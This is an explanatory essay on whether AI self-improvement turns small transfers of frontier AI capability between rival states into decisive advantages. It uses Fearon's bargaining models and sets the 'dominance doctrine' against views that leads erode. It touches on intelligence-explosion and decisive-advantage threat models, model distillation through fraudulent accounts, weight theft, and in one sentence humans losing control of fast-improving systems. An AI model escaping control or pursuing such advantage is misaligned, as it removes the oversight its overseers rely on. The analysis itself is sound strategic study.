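# Whether AI self-improvement turns small capability concessions into decisive advantages

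## What an AI concession is, and why it can weaken the giver later

A capability concession is frontier AI capability that one state gives or sells to a rival, or lets the rival obtain. Frontier AI means the most capable systems of the day, and the United States and China lead in building them. A government might make such a concession to earn export revenue, to get something else in a wider deal, or because stopping a leak seems worse than tolerating it.

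Rivals have long given each other land or money in exchange for peace. Frontier AI differs from most such concessions because AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. A rival that receives some capability may use it to build better AI, grow stronger, and come back with larger demands. Judging how serious this worry is requires both political scientists' models of how states bargain under the threat of war and economists' models of how AI speeds up AI research.

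### What changes hands

The most complete concession a state could make is to hand over a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, train it further, and remove the developer's built-in restrictions. The weights reveal much less about how the developer produced them, and they are useless without chips to run them on.

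Algorithmic knowledge is knowing how to design and train a model so that a given result takes less computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) measures it by the computing a developer needs in training to reach a fixed level of capability. Because of better algorithms, training a model to predict text as well as OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) took 700 times less computing in 2026 than in 2019. A recipient can therefore gain a great deal from knowledge without new hardware. Knowledge is also the hardest form of concession to track, since engineers who change employers take some of it with them.

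Chips supply computing power, which a developer can use to train a model, test new ideas in experiments, or run finished models, including models that do research. Access to a model is the most limited concession. The recipient sends tasks to the model over a network and gets answers back, while the weights stay on the owner's machines and the owner can end the arrangement at any time. But the recipient keeps the answers and can train its own model on them.

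Tolerated theft can transfer weights, knowledge or both. It is a concession because the victim knows of the theft, or could easily find out, and decides not to do what stopping it would require. How much a state concedes this way depends on what it could have protected. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage in advanced AI short-lived. If they are right, much of what a state appears to give away is something it would have lost anyway.

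Unlike a state that cedes an island, a state that shares its model weights or explains a training method keeps what it gives, and its own AI works as well as before. Chips are a partial exception, because a chip sold abroad does no work at home, though the seller has the money and the factory can make another. In each case, the giver's position relative to the recipient weakens. That would hardly matter if the two were only customers of the same technology, but it matters between rivals because, as Katzke and Futerman (2025) write in *The Manhattan Trap*, "Advantage is necessarily relative." In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) give the standard explanation from international relations, which is that states try to preserve their relative power because no central authority protects them from one another.

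### Why some deal beats war

Relative power matters even if nobody ever fights, because it sets the terms of peace. The usual account of how it does so comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why rational states ever fight. Both sides know beforehand that war is costly, and they could avoid that cost by agreeing in advance to whatever division of the spoils the war would produce.

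His model treats war as a costly lottery. The winner takes everything in dispute, chance plays a part in who wins, and fighting destroys some of the value. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, writes *d* for the fraction of the stakes that fighting destroys. Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would destroy 20% of the value (*d* = 0.2). A can then expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80 because war destroys the other 0.20. Any peaceful division that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as war would, and the width of that range equals the value that war would destroy.

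Now suppose A holds only 0.40. It expects more than that from a war, so its threat to fight is believable. B can keep the peace by conceding another 0.08, which leaves it with 0.52, far above the 0.32 it could expect from a war. Powell shows that when one agreement settles a dispute for good, both sides know the facts, and fighting causes any loss at all, the satisfied state does better to appease than to fight, however large the concession has to be.

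Fearon's result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, that neither side enjoys gambling with its survival, and that the states can divide the stakes finely enough to hit the acceptable range. He doubts that indivisible stakes explain many wars, since states can usually add side payments, and he finds two better explanations. The first is private information. A state knows things about its own strength that it has reasons to hide or exaggerate, so each side may misjudge what the other would accept. This could well be a problem with AI because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI the way they count missiles, though better information would help. The second explanation is the commitment problem, which applies even when both sides know everything.

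### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it once it is stronger. No court can force a state to keep its promises. Suppose A expects to be much more powerful in ten years. It would like to promise B moderate behaviour in return for being left alone now, but B can foresee that a stronger A will have every reason to ask for more, and that B will have little choice but to agree. In Fearon's account, the declining state may attack early to avoid the peace it would otherwise have to accept later, even if it does not fear a future attack.

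The difficulty remains even if A has good intentions, because it comes from A's situation. Fearon's example is Russia before 1914. Austrian and German leaders expected Russia to press harder in the Balkans as it grew stronger, whether or not it wanted to conquer anyone. A Russian promise of restraint would not have been worth proposing, because it was clearly unenforceable.

In that case the shift in power came from Russia's own growth. A concession can itself shift power if the thing conceded is a source of strength. Fearon gives strategic territory as an example. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The islands were worth little compared with avoiding a war. Finland's government refused to cede them, largely because it feared Stalin would use the advantage to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

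A concession that strengthens A can remove B's reason to concede, as the numbers above show. Suppose B's concession satisfies A today but also raises A's chance of winning a war from 0.6 to 0.9, and the two states face each other again every year. From next year on, A can expect 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from fighting and will accept no less, so B keeps at most 0.28. If B fights today, while A's chance is still 0.6, B can expect 0.32 in every year to come. B will fight now if it cares enough about the later years, even though both sides would have done better with a permanent split anywhere inside the original range. If the concession raised A's chance only to 0.7, A's minimum would be 0.56 and B could keep up to 0.44, so B would still do better by conceding. Whether a concession that strengthens the recipient is a mistake therefore depends on the size and speed of the shift, and a 1996 model by Fearon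 and a condition Powell published in 2006 give the exact threshold.

Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes calm its rivals by transferring some of its new strength to them, and that the old European practice of territorial "compensation" worked roughly this way. Frontier AI looks like an awkward case of strategic territory because a state can't hand back a training method as it could a province, and if it returned or deleted a set of weights, the other side couldn't easily verify that no copy remained. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that very advanced AI would let countries make binding commitments, which would address the underlying problem, but states have to decide about concessions before they have such systems.

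The likelihood of war is disputed. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's account and claims that commitment problems in particular add to a significant risk of war before one state reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, though they think the risk would rise if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. The bargaining argument matters even if the sceptics are right, because a giver that will never fight still has to accept the terms its stronger rival can demand.

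### Feedback in AI research

A small concession of AI capability could cause a large shift in power because AI capability, unlike a ceded island, might help produce more of itself. Researchers use existing models to write code and to design and run experiments. Some of that work leads to better algorithms, which go into the next model and make it more useful to the researchers. The strength of this feedback loop depends on how much a given improvement in today's models adds to the capabilities of the next generation.

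People often call the whole process "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that has caused much confusion. In a research note for METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI systems, two of Cunningham's co-authors list some of the ways people use it. Some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development that runs with no human involvement. These conditions are very different, so an argument about concessions that switches between them will go wrong.

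Cunningham and colleagues observe that most technologies help improve themselves to some degree, and that AI has done so for a long time. Full automation of research, in which AI does all the work that human researchers do now, is a much stronger condition. Even that would not necessarily lead to runaway progress, because each further improvement may be harder to find than the last, and automated researchers may still have to wait for chips or data. The statistician I. J. Good thought it would, writing in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

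Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as chips and staff. This is a demanding condition. Suppose AI technology has a level of 100 and research adds 10 in a year, which is 10% growth. Once the level reaches 200, research has to add 20 a year to keep growth at 10%. If better AI raises the yearly addition only to 15 with the same chips and staff, research gets more done than before, but growth slows to 7.5%. If the addition rises to 30, growth increases to 15% and the acceleration is self-sustaining.

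Observers cannot tell these cases apart from the speed of AI progress alone. Rapid progress may come from ever more chips and people, with little help from feedback. Conversely, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a theoretical paper from 2026, shows that a system can enter the self-amplifying regime before any acceleration is visible. A government deciding on a concession could therefore mistake either regime for the other.

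### Decisive strategic advantage

The most extreme of these worries is a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term for advantages that would permit "complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper uses a narrower test, under which the holder must have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Both standards are high, and they are harder to meet when rivals are stronger. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism community, notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be sufficient today, and that dominating others may take far more than the ability to destroy them.

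The bargaining example shows why. Even if A were certain to win, a war that destroyed 20% of the stakes would be worth only 0.8 to it, and B could still hold out for a share of the remaining 0.2. To dictate terms, A must be certain of winning a war that would destroy little. That is hard to achieve against a nuclear power, so Katzke and Futerman hold that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it undermined the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation. A concession can do the giver serious harm long before that point, as B's fall from 0.52 to 0.28 shows.

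The jump in A's chances from 0.6 to 0.9 was an assumption, though, and bargaining theory can't supply the number. For AI, estimating it would require knowing how a capability handed over today affects power later. That depends on how much the capability speeds up the recipient's research, how far the giver has advanced in the meantime, and how much advantage the resulting difference gives in a conflict.

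## Two opposed views of what a small lead is worth

Some writers on AI competition expect a small lead in AI to grow until nobody can catch the leader, which would make even a modest capability concession dangerous. Others expect leads to shrink as rivals copy the leader, so they think a transfer of AI matters roughly as much as a transfer of any other advanced technology.

The first view seems to have more influence in the United States. In the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a critic of this view who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China calls it the dominant narrative in Washington's AI policy circles. In this narrative, whoever first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at all mental work, will gain a decisive strategic advantage.

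Few people in this debate write about concessions directly. They mostly argue about whether the United States should race, restrict chip exports or cooperate with China, so readers have to infer what those arguments imply for a state considering sharing or selling some AI.

### The case that a small lead compounds

I. J. Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines did not depend on competition between projects. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build such a machine would get far enough ahead to dominate everyone else. The answer depends heavily on how fast the machine improves. A competitor six months behind has no time to respond if AI goes from human level to vastly superhuman in days, but six months may hardly matter if the process takes decades.

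In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, applied the idea to the chip trade. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released models that came close to American ones at lower cost, and Amodei argued that this did not undermine the case for restricting chip exports to China. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a given model about fourfold a year. But he said developers put the savings into smarter models and spend as much as before or more, so chips remain the deciding input.

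Amodei expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He said it was unclear whether this monopoly would last, but because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage."

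Anthropic's *2028* (2026) restates the argument with fewer hedges. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find more ways to improve its algorithms. As AI models do more of the research, this effect grows stronger, and an advantage in computing power becomes an advantage in algorithms and then a lasting lead. The company thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stop Chinese developers from evading chip controls and copying American models. Anthropic competes with those developers and would gain from the policies it recommends, though people outside the company make much the same argument.

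The fullest reconstruction of the view is by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, who call it the "dominance doctrine". Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects some further reasons for it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Put together, the argument runs as follows:

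1. AI systems will come to do most or all of the work of AI research. If chips or energy then hold the research back, AI can help with that too, for instance by designing better chips and speeding up their production.
2. From then on, a developer's rate of progress depends mainly on how good its best AI already is. The leader pulls away from everyone else, and does so faster and faster.
3. There is a lot of room for improvement. Chip production and algorithms could both advance by many orders of magnitude, so the gap can become very large before anything stops it.
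4. A large enough lead in AI gives its holder new weapons and a much more productive economy, and eventually the ability to neutralise its rivals at little cost.
5. Nothing the leader promised beforehand will bind it once it has that ability.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Amadori and colleagues state it strongly: any actor that crosses the threshold first with even a small lead can make that lead insurmountable. They quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose forecasts have reportedly had some influence in American policy circles. He thinks a lead of only months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from AI that is far superhuman. They also quote an Anthropic pitch deck with one of the few dated versions of the claim, a prediction that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far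 ahead for anyone to catch in later cycles.

Delaney sees no threshold at which the United States wins by arriving a week before China. He thinks the gap in capability matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing as a great power if its AI always stays nearly as good as American AI. He gives about a 70% probability that China will *expect* to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That expectation could be enough to make Chinese leaders act, even if it were false.

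LawAI, a research group on law and AI, notes that each extension of a lead in the AI race could be worth more than the last, unlike in a footrace, where the winner gets the same prize whatever the margin. It raises this as an objection readers might make to its own case for cooperation. If the objection is sound, a state has reason to care about a small change in its lead even when it is comfortably ahead.

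On the fifth premise, Delaney considers how the United States could reassure China. For example, it could write rules that forbid its AI to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a new AI without this safeguard. He suspects that the government would be reluctant to accept such strict limits. The commitment problem would be severe, because international pressure, which usually gives states some reason to keep their word, would no longer work on a state that no coalition could resist.

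Some people who believe that leads compound don't expect this to end in conquest. Anthropic expects a continuing contest and rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has conclusively won. In this weaker view, a lead lasts and grows but never lets its holder dictate terms to everyone, which would still be enough to worry a state considering a concession.

### Why capability would be unlike land

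If B cedes an island with a good harbour to A, A gains whatever the harbour is worth. A may use the harbour to press for more, as Finland feared Stalin would, but B can then decide again whether to give way. On the first view, a transferred AI capability keeps growing after A receives it, without any further decision by B, so its value at the time of transfer is a poor guide to what B has given up.

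In the earlier numerical example, B was better off making a concession that raised A's chance of winning a war to 0.7, but might fight rather than make one that raised it to 0.9. On the first view, an AI transfer can look like the 0.7 concession when B agrees to it and turn into the 0.9 concession before B can do much about it.

Timing would also matter more than it does with land. If B hands over an improvement while AI does only a little of the work of AI research, A gets mainly a useful product. A comparable improvement handed over just as AI is taking over most of the research may let A start compounding its own improvements sooner.

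But an argument about small leads does not apply directly to small concessions. The dominance doctrine is about a leader pulling away, and a state that gives up frontier capability is normally the leader and normally still ahead after the transfer. If small leads compound, the giver should keep pulling away, just from a smaller lead. So the concession has to hurt the giver in some other way. The recipient could overtake the giver by combining what it received with more chips, staff or electricity than the giver has. Alternatively, the giver could miss out on a superiority it would have reached, and have to bargain with a rival to whom it could have dictated terms.

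Both views appear in Amodei's essay. If China gets millions of chips, he expects two AI powers, and the United States loses its chance of a lasting monopoly. But he doubts that the balance would hold. Even if the chips only brought China's AI level with America's, China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and with its large industrial base this might give it a commanding lead.

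Amodei is fairly relaxed about small transfers of chips. Reports at the time said DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, costing around $1 billion, and he thought it very likely that some of them had been smuggled. He did not consider this a failure of export controls, because he thought they were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade, but they would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion.

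That seems right even if one accepts everything else in the first view. A buyer who wants twice the computing power has to obtain twice the chips, but a recipient of weights or training methods can use them on every chip it already owns. The worry about *small* concessions therefore applies mainly to weights and knowledge.

### The case that leads erode

The most developed reply is by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*. Their target is the claim that it serves a country's own interest to build AGI before its rivals do. They accept for much of the paper that AGI is feasible soon and would give whoever controlled it a decisive advantage, and argue that racing would be a mistake anyway. Later they question the decisive advantage itself. Their reasons, with those of some other writers, add up to this argument:

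1. A decisive advantage requires a wide gap in capability, and no single step forward provides one.
2. Wide gaps are hard to open, because pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it.
3. A state that can't build a frontier model may be able to steal one.
4. AI turns into military strength slowly, since strength depends heavily on having large numbers of the most important weapons.
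5. A leader that gets far ahead anyway may provoke an attack on its AI programme or lose control of its own systems.

To explain the first premise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum number the successive levels of AI capability. People who favour racing seem to imagine some level at which AI can dominate anyone whose AI is one level lower. But AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 and not a rival just behind. Delaney could agree with all of this, since he too thinks the gap is what matters. He disagrees with them about whether a gap that wide would ever open.

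They support the second premise with Brundage and Werner's *America First Meets Safety First* (2025), which responds to Amodei by name. Brundage and Werner think that building powerful AI takes mainly scale and skill. In their view, China has more than enough skilled engineers but lacks computing power, and Washington can only delay its getting more. They accept that export controls have slowed China down, but they forecast that China will have very powerful AI at some point, even if American AI remains better.

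They also cite scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves as its developer uses more computing power and data. Ten times the computing power gives much less than ten times the performance, so a rival with a tenth of the computing power may not be far behind, and the leader must spend enormous sums to stay a little further ahead.

Amodei draws the opposite conclusion from the same laws. In his hypothetical example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. These are diminishing returns in Brundage and Werner's sense, because each further 20 percentage points costs ten times as much. But Amodei thinks a tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between an undergraduate and someone with a PhD, and that such differences matter hugely in practice. Who is right depends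 on what the extra skill allows its owner to do, including how much it speeds up research, which the curve doesn't show.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a follower can catch up by distillation, training its own model on answers from the leader's model. But they concede that future AI systems may find more efficient ways to train models, and that these gains might not run into the diminishing returns that affect computing power and data. Each generation could then find better algorithms for the next, which could lead to large leads. They call the matter an open question.

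People who expect AI to become extremely capable soon can also hold this view. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He still expects other states to stay close to the United States in AI capability, because US AI companies are far from able to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their work.

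The fourth premise concerns military matters more than AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on how earlier general-purpose technologies changed military power. Based on that history, Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that states could quickly turn AI advances into military dominance. Robotics has also progressed relatively slowly, which limits how fast AI could help a country manufacture drones and other weapons. James Fearon, whose theory of war supplies the bargaining framework, is sceptical too, arguing in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers.

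A different group of sceptics doubts that AI will be so extraordinary. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this outlook its usual name in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform economies because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. Amadori and colleagues call a broader family of such views the "replacement doctrine". Its adherents expect AI to automate anywhere from part of human work to nearly all of it, but they generally agree that it will not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over all others.

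If they are right, a government can treat a capability concession like the sale of any other advanced technology. It should still ask what the recipient's army or intelligence services might do with the product, and set its terms accordingly, but it has no special reason to fear runaway growth. A single concession also matters less on Brundage's view, because he thinks a rival will get powerful AI anyway. But he expects that AI to be dangerous, so he wants the two countries to agree on safety and security standards.

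The last premise would matter most if the first view were otherwise correct. A country that saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage would have strong reasons to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres. Very rapid progress would also leave less time for caution, making humans more likely to lose control of the systems. Then no state would have the advantage, even though one state's AI was far ahead of everyone else's. Amadori and colleagues point out that the people most worried about this largely agree with the dominance doctrine on how fast and how far AI will progress, but disagree with it about whether anyone will be in control at the end.

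Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that none of their considerations is conclusive. In their rough, illustrative table of payoffs, they lower the value of racing when the rival holds back from 4 to 3 to reflect their doubts about a decisive advantage. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers, but the reduction is modest and far from showing that leads in AI don't matter.

### How both sides use theft as evidence

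Both sides think that AI companies protect their models badly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level security scale, on which a company at the top level could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and reaching the top levels would take them far more than a few months. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers open thousands of fraudulent accounts to distil American models. It adds that they also use American models as tools in their own AI research, so in its view access alone can contribute to the recipient's progress.

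Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see theft as a reason to think that no lead will last, since a competitor that falls behind can steal the leader's weights and catch up to near the frontier if it has the skill to use and improve them. People who believe that advantages compound are alarmed by the same theft because it gives the thief a better starting point for everything it builds afterwards.

However, the faster the leader improves, the sooner a stolen model goes out of date. To stay close, the thief has to keep stealing models or be able to improve the stolen one at a similar pace. Delaney lists continued theft as a reason why China might not feel threatened. If China can still steal unsecured weights deep into an intelligence explosion, a large gap may never open. But he adds that with fewer chips, China might not be competitive even with the same models.

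On the first view, theft is dangerous and a lead can last, but these two claims are in some tension. If a rival with a stolen copy can improve it as fast as the owner can, theft is very dangerous, but the owner's lead was never durable, since one successful theft erases most of it. If the rival has too few chips to keep up even with a copy, the lead is durable, but the theft does limited harm. Both claims can be true only if the owner can prevent most theft, or if a thief would benefit for some time without catching up. Anthropic takes roughly this position. It thinks that smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation have kept Chinese developers close, and that the American lead would grow if the government dealt with all three.

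The second view has its own problem when the concession is tolerated theft. It may well be right that leads will be short because states steal, but a government deciding how hard to fight theft cannot treat all future theft as given, because some of it depends on that decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that developers may be able to secure their models with AI's help, and that nobody yet knows whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

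### Where the two views part

Neither side has to be right about everything, and a person could accept the first view on some points and the second on others. For capability concessions, the dispute comes down to four questions:

1. How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research? If the AI of both states simply doubles in capability every year, the follower stays exactly as many months behind as it was, even though the absolute difference in capability grows. For the leader to gain time on the follower, being ahead has to make its AI improve at a faster *rate*. The first view depends on this, and diminishing returns are the main reason to doubt it.

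2. What does the recipient have besides the transferred capability? Amodei stresses chips, which China lacks, and Brundage and Werner stress engineers, which it has. A recipient that is short of chips may gain little from a copied model, while one that has plenty of everything else may overtake the giver.

3. How much power does more capable AI give a state over its rivals? Anthropic thinks a government could put new capabilities in cyberattack or drone coordination into the field within weeks. Others think that factories, the number of weapons and nuclear deterrence will continue to count for more.

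4. How much time do the two states have? The giver needs time to notice that a concession has strengthened its rival more than expected, and to respond while it still can. Delaney sees a similar issue for China as it watches the United States. A takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to react. A much faster one might take it by surprise, and a much slower one might never produce a decisive advantage at all.

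## When bargaining survives a concession that shifts power

In bargaining theory, a capability concession differs from an ordinary sale because it strengthens the recipient and can lead to another demand. Even so, in the theory's models, a giver that knows each concession will lead to the next can do at least as well by continuing to concede as by fighting. The theory therefore doesn't support refusing the first demand at the risk of war just because more will follow. Bargains fail when a large shift in power comes all at once.

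Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call appeasement that strengthens the rival "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who tried to buy off Danish invaders. They add that a sequence of short-term deals may still keep the peace if power rises continuously with wealth and the recipient honors each deal while it lasts. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, worked out how such deals can keep the peace.

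### Fearon's model step by step

Two states, A and B, share a stock of resources. Fearon has territory in mind, but the model fits anything that is worth having and also produces military power. A's share is x and B's is 1 − x. The success function p(x) is the probability that A would win a war, given its share. It is 0 when A has nothing, never falls as x grows, and is 1 when A has everything. Each period runs as follows:

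1. A picks a new division, in which its own share is y, and presents it to B as an accomplished fact. For example, A might simply seize a strip of land.
2. B either accepts or goes to war to reverse it.
3. If B fights, A wins with probability p(x). The old division sets the odds, because A has had no time to turn its latest gain into military strength. The winner takes everything for good, and each side pays a one-off cost c.
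4. If B accepts, A enjoys y and B enjoys 1 − y for that period. The next period starts from y, so A would win a war then with probability p(y).

The discount factor, δ, is the weight a state puts on the next period relative to the present one. Holding everything forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 if δ is 0.9 and 100 if δ is 0.99. If B fights now, its expected payoff is therefore (1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c.

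A can raise its demand until B is only just willing to accept, and B knows that A will do the same next period. After accepting, B can look forward to nothing better than the value of a war at the new, worse odds. A's best demand y therefore solves this equation:

(1 − p(x))/(1 − δ) − c = (1 − y) + δ[(1 − p(y))/(1 − δ) − c]

The left side is what B gets by fighting now. The right side is what B gets from one period of peace with what it has left, plus the discounted value of fighting next period. A larger y leaves B with less to enjoy and a worse chance of winning later. If p(x) is continuous, so that a small enough change in shares changes the odds only slightly, the right side falls without jumps as y rises, and some demand makes the two sides equal unless B is so weak that A can demand everything.

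B accepts this demand because fighting would get it nothing more. A prefers it to war because peace spares both states the cost of fighting, and A, which makes all the offers, keeps the whole saving. Fearon proves that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither state could gain by changing its plans at any stage, and that war never happens in it. B concedes even though A can't promise to stop asking for more. The proof requires that neither state is risk-seeking, that they can divide the resources as finely as they like, and that p(x) is continuous.

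The equation can also favour B. If B is militarily strong but holds little, B would rather fight than accept the current division, so A has to concede part of its share to avoid a war.

### Peace can end in elimination

The simplest success function is p(x) = x, under which a state with 60% of the resources has a 60% chance of winning. The equation then gives y = x + c(1 − δ)², so A gains a slice of the same size every period. Let c = 1, so that each state loses as much from a war as everything in dispute yields in one period. Each slice is then 0.01 if δ is 0.9 and 0.0001 if δ is 0.99. Starting from an even split, A reaches a share of 0.9 after 40 periods in the first case and 4,000 in the second.

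B keeps conceding slices until it has nothing left. With δ at 0.9, B would lose as much by fighting over its last tenth as it could expect to win, so at that point it gives up the rest without a fight. "No war" in this model therefore means only that the states waste nothing on fighting, and one of them can still disappear.

B goes along with this because its position is worth 4, which is also what it could expect from a war. Keeping half forever would be worth 5, but B has no way to hold A to that. B's elimination is also 40 periods away, and at δ = 0.9 anything that far off has a weight of only about 1.5%. B's position would also be worth 4 in a dispute over something that has no effect on power, with A's chance of winning fixed at 0.5. In that case, A demands c(1 − δ), or 0.1, in the first period and never gets any more. When the resources themselves produce power, B resists harder and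 gives up only 0.01 at a time, but the demands continue.

So the result depends on B's leaders caring less about the distant future than the near future. The more they care about the distant future, the closer δ is to 1 and the smaller the slices, though they never reach zero. As long as A can make its demands small enough, B always does at least as well by giving up the next slice as by refusing.

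A period in this model is the time a state needs to respond to a demand and turn its latest gain into military strength. AI could shorten that time, but with p(x) = x this would barely speed up B's decline. If a period lasts a month instead of a year, and B's impatience per year and the cost of war stay the same, the monthly slices add up to about 0.011 a year, compared with 0.01 for yearly periods.

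### Steep and flat success functions

With other success functions, the long-run outcome can be very different. Fearon considers straight lines through the point where equal resources give equal odds:

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The slope b is how much A's chance of winning rises per unit increase in its share of resources. If b is below 1, the function is flat, and even a poor state has a fair chance. With b = 0.5, a state with a tenth of the resources still wins 30% of the time. If b is above 1, the function is steep. With b = 3, a state with a third of the resources or less is certain to lose.

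International relations scholars call the flat case "defense dominance" and the steep case "offense dominance". They also use these terms for other things, such as the advantage of striking first. Here the terms refer only to how strongly resources affect the odds.

For these lines, the division at which A would neither demand nor concede anything is ½ + c(1 − δ)/(1 − b). With c still 1 and δ still 0.9, this is ½ + 0.1/(1 − b).

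If b = 0.5, this division is 0.7, and the states move towards it from any starting point except those at the very ends, where the flat line has to jump to 0 or 1. The remaining distance shrinks by about 9% each period. If A starts with 0.5, it has about 0.52 after one period and 0.62 after ten. If it starts with 0.9, it has to hand resources back, because B's tenth is worth far less than B's 30% chance of winning everything. The conceding side's holdings shrink faster than its power, so it becomes less willing to concede more. The states settle at 0.7 rather than 0.5 because A makes all the offers.

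If b = 3, the formula gives 0.45, but the balance is now unstable because any distance from 0.45 *grows* by about 7% per period. If A starts with 0.46, its share rises slowly at first and then faster, and after a little over forty periods B is close to giving up. If A starts with 0.44, its share falls to 0.1, and B stops there because it would lose more by fighting for the last tenth than it would gain. The only reason A keeps a remnant when its share falls, and B does not in the opposite case, is that A makes the offers.

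B can lose its independence while it still holds a substantial share of the resources. If A starts with a share of 0.5, it has about 0.63 after nineteen periods. B still has more than a third, but its chance of winning a war is now so low that it would expect to lose more than it gained by fighting.

Suppose B gives A 0.02 once and gets nothing in return. With the flat function, the gift has no lasting effect, because the states end up at 0.7 with or without it. With the steep function, a gift that takes A from 0.44 to 0.46 decides which state ends up with nearly everything, and no war occurs either way. If A already had 0.55, the same gift would only make the same outcome arrive sooner. A small concession can therefore be decisive in this model if the success function is steep and the two states are close to the tipping point. Feedback in AI research could matter by making the function steeper.

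Even then, the change is gradual, because the distance from the tipping point can grow by at most a factor of 1/δ per period, or about 11% here, however steep the line is. When each gain would strengthen A a lot, B will tolerate only very small gains, so A has to ask for less.

Fearon shows that most of these results don't depend on letting A make all the offers. He considers any bargaining procedure that gives both states the option to fight in every period, and looks at peaceful sequences of deals that move in only one direction. With smooth curves that are flat around the middle, all such sequences lead to a roughly equal division unless the starting point is extreme. With curves that are steep there, any sequence that starts far enough from equality leads to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker side.

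The exception is when p(x) = x. Neither state is ever dissatisfied in this case, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the bargaining procedure, and B is slowly eliminated because A makes the offers.

### Lumps and jumps

Everything so far assumes that A can ask for exactly as much as B will tolerate. Suppose instead that resources come in pieces.

With the same steep function (b = 3), if A holds 0.6, its chance of winning is 0.8. War is then worth 8 − 1 = 7 to A, while living with 0.6 forever is worth 6, so A is dissatisfied. War is worth 2 − 1 = 1 to B, and by the equation B would give up about 0.01 to avoid it. But if the smallest piece they can transfer is 0.02, giving it up leaves B with 0.38 this period and a 14% chance of winning in the next, when its position is worth only 0.4. After discounting, the total is 0.74, which is less than the 1 B gets from war. So B fights, and A prefers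 war to dropping its demand. The two states end up with a combined 8 out of a possible 10 because they could not find a small enough concession.

Fearon shows that however small the smallest piece is, a sufficiently patient B will fight rather than give it to a dissatisfied A. But if neither state is dissatisfied, as with p(x) = x, B refuses to give up the piece and A does not think it is worth a war, so indivisibility preserves both the existing division and the peace. In this version of the model, states go to war when power is moderately unbalanced and stay at peace when it is roughly equal or extremely unequal.

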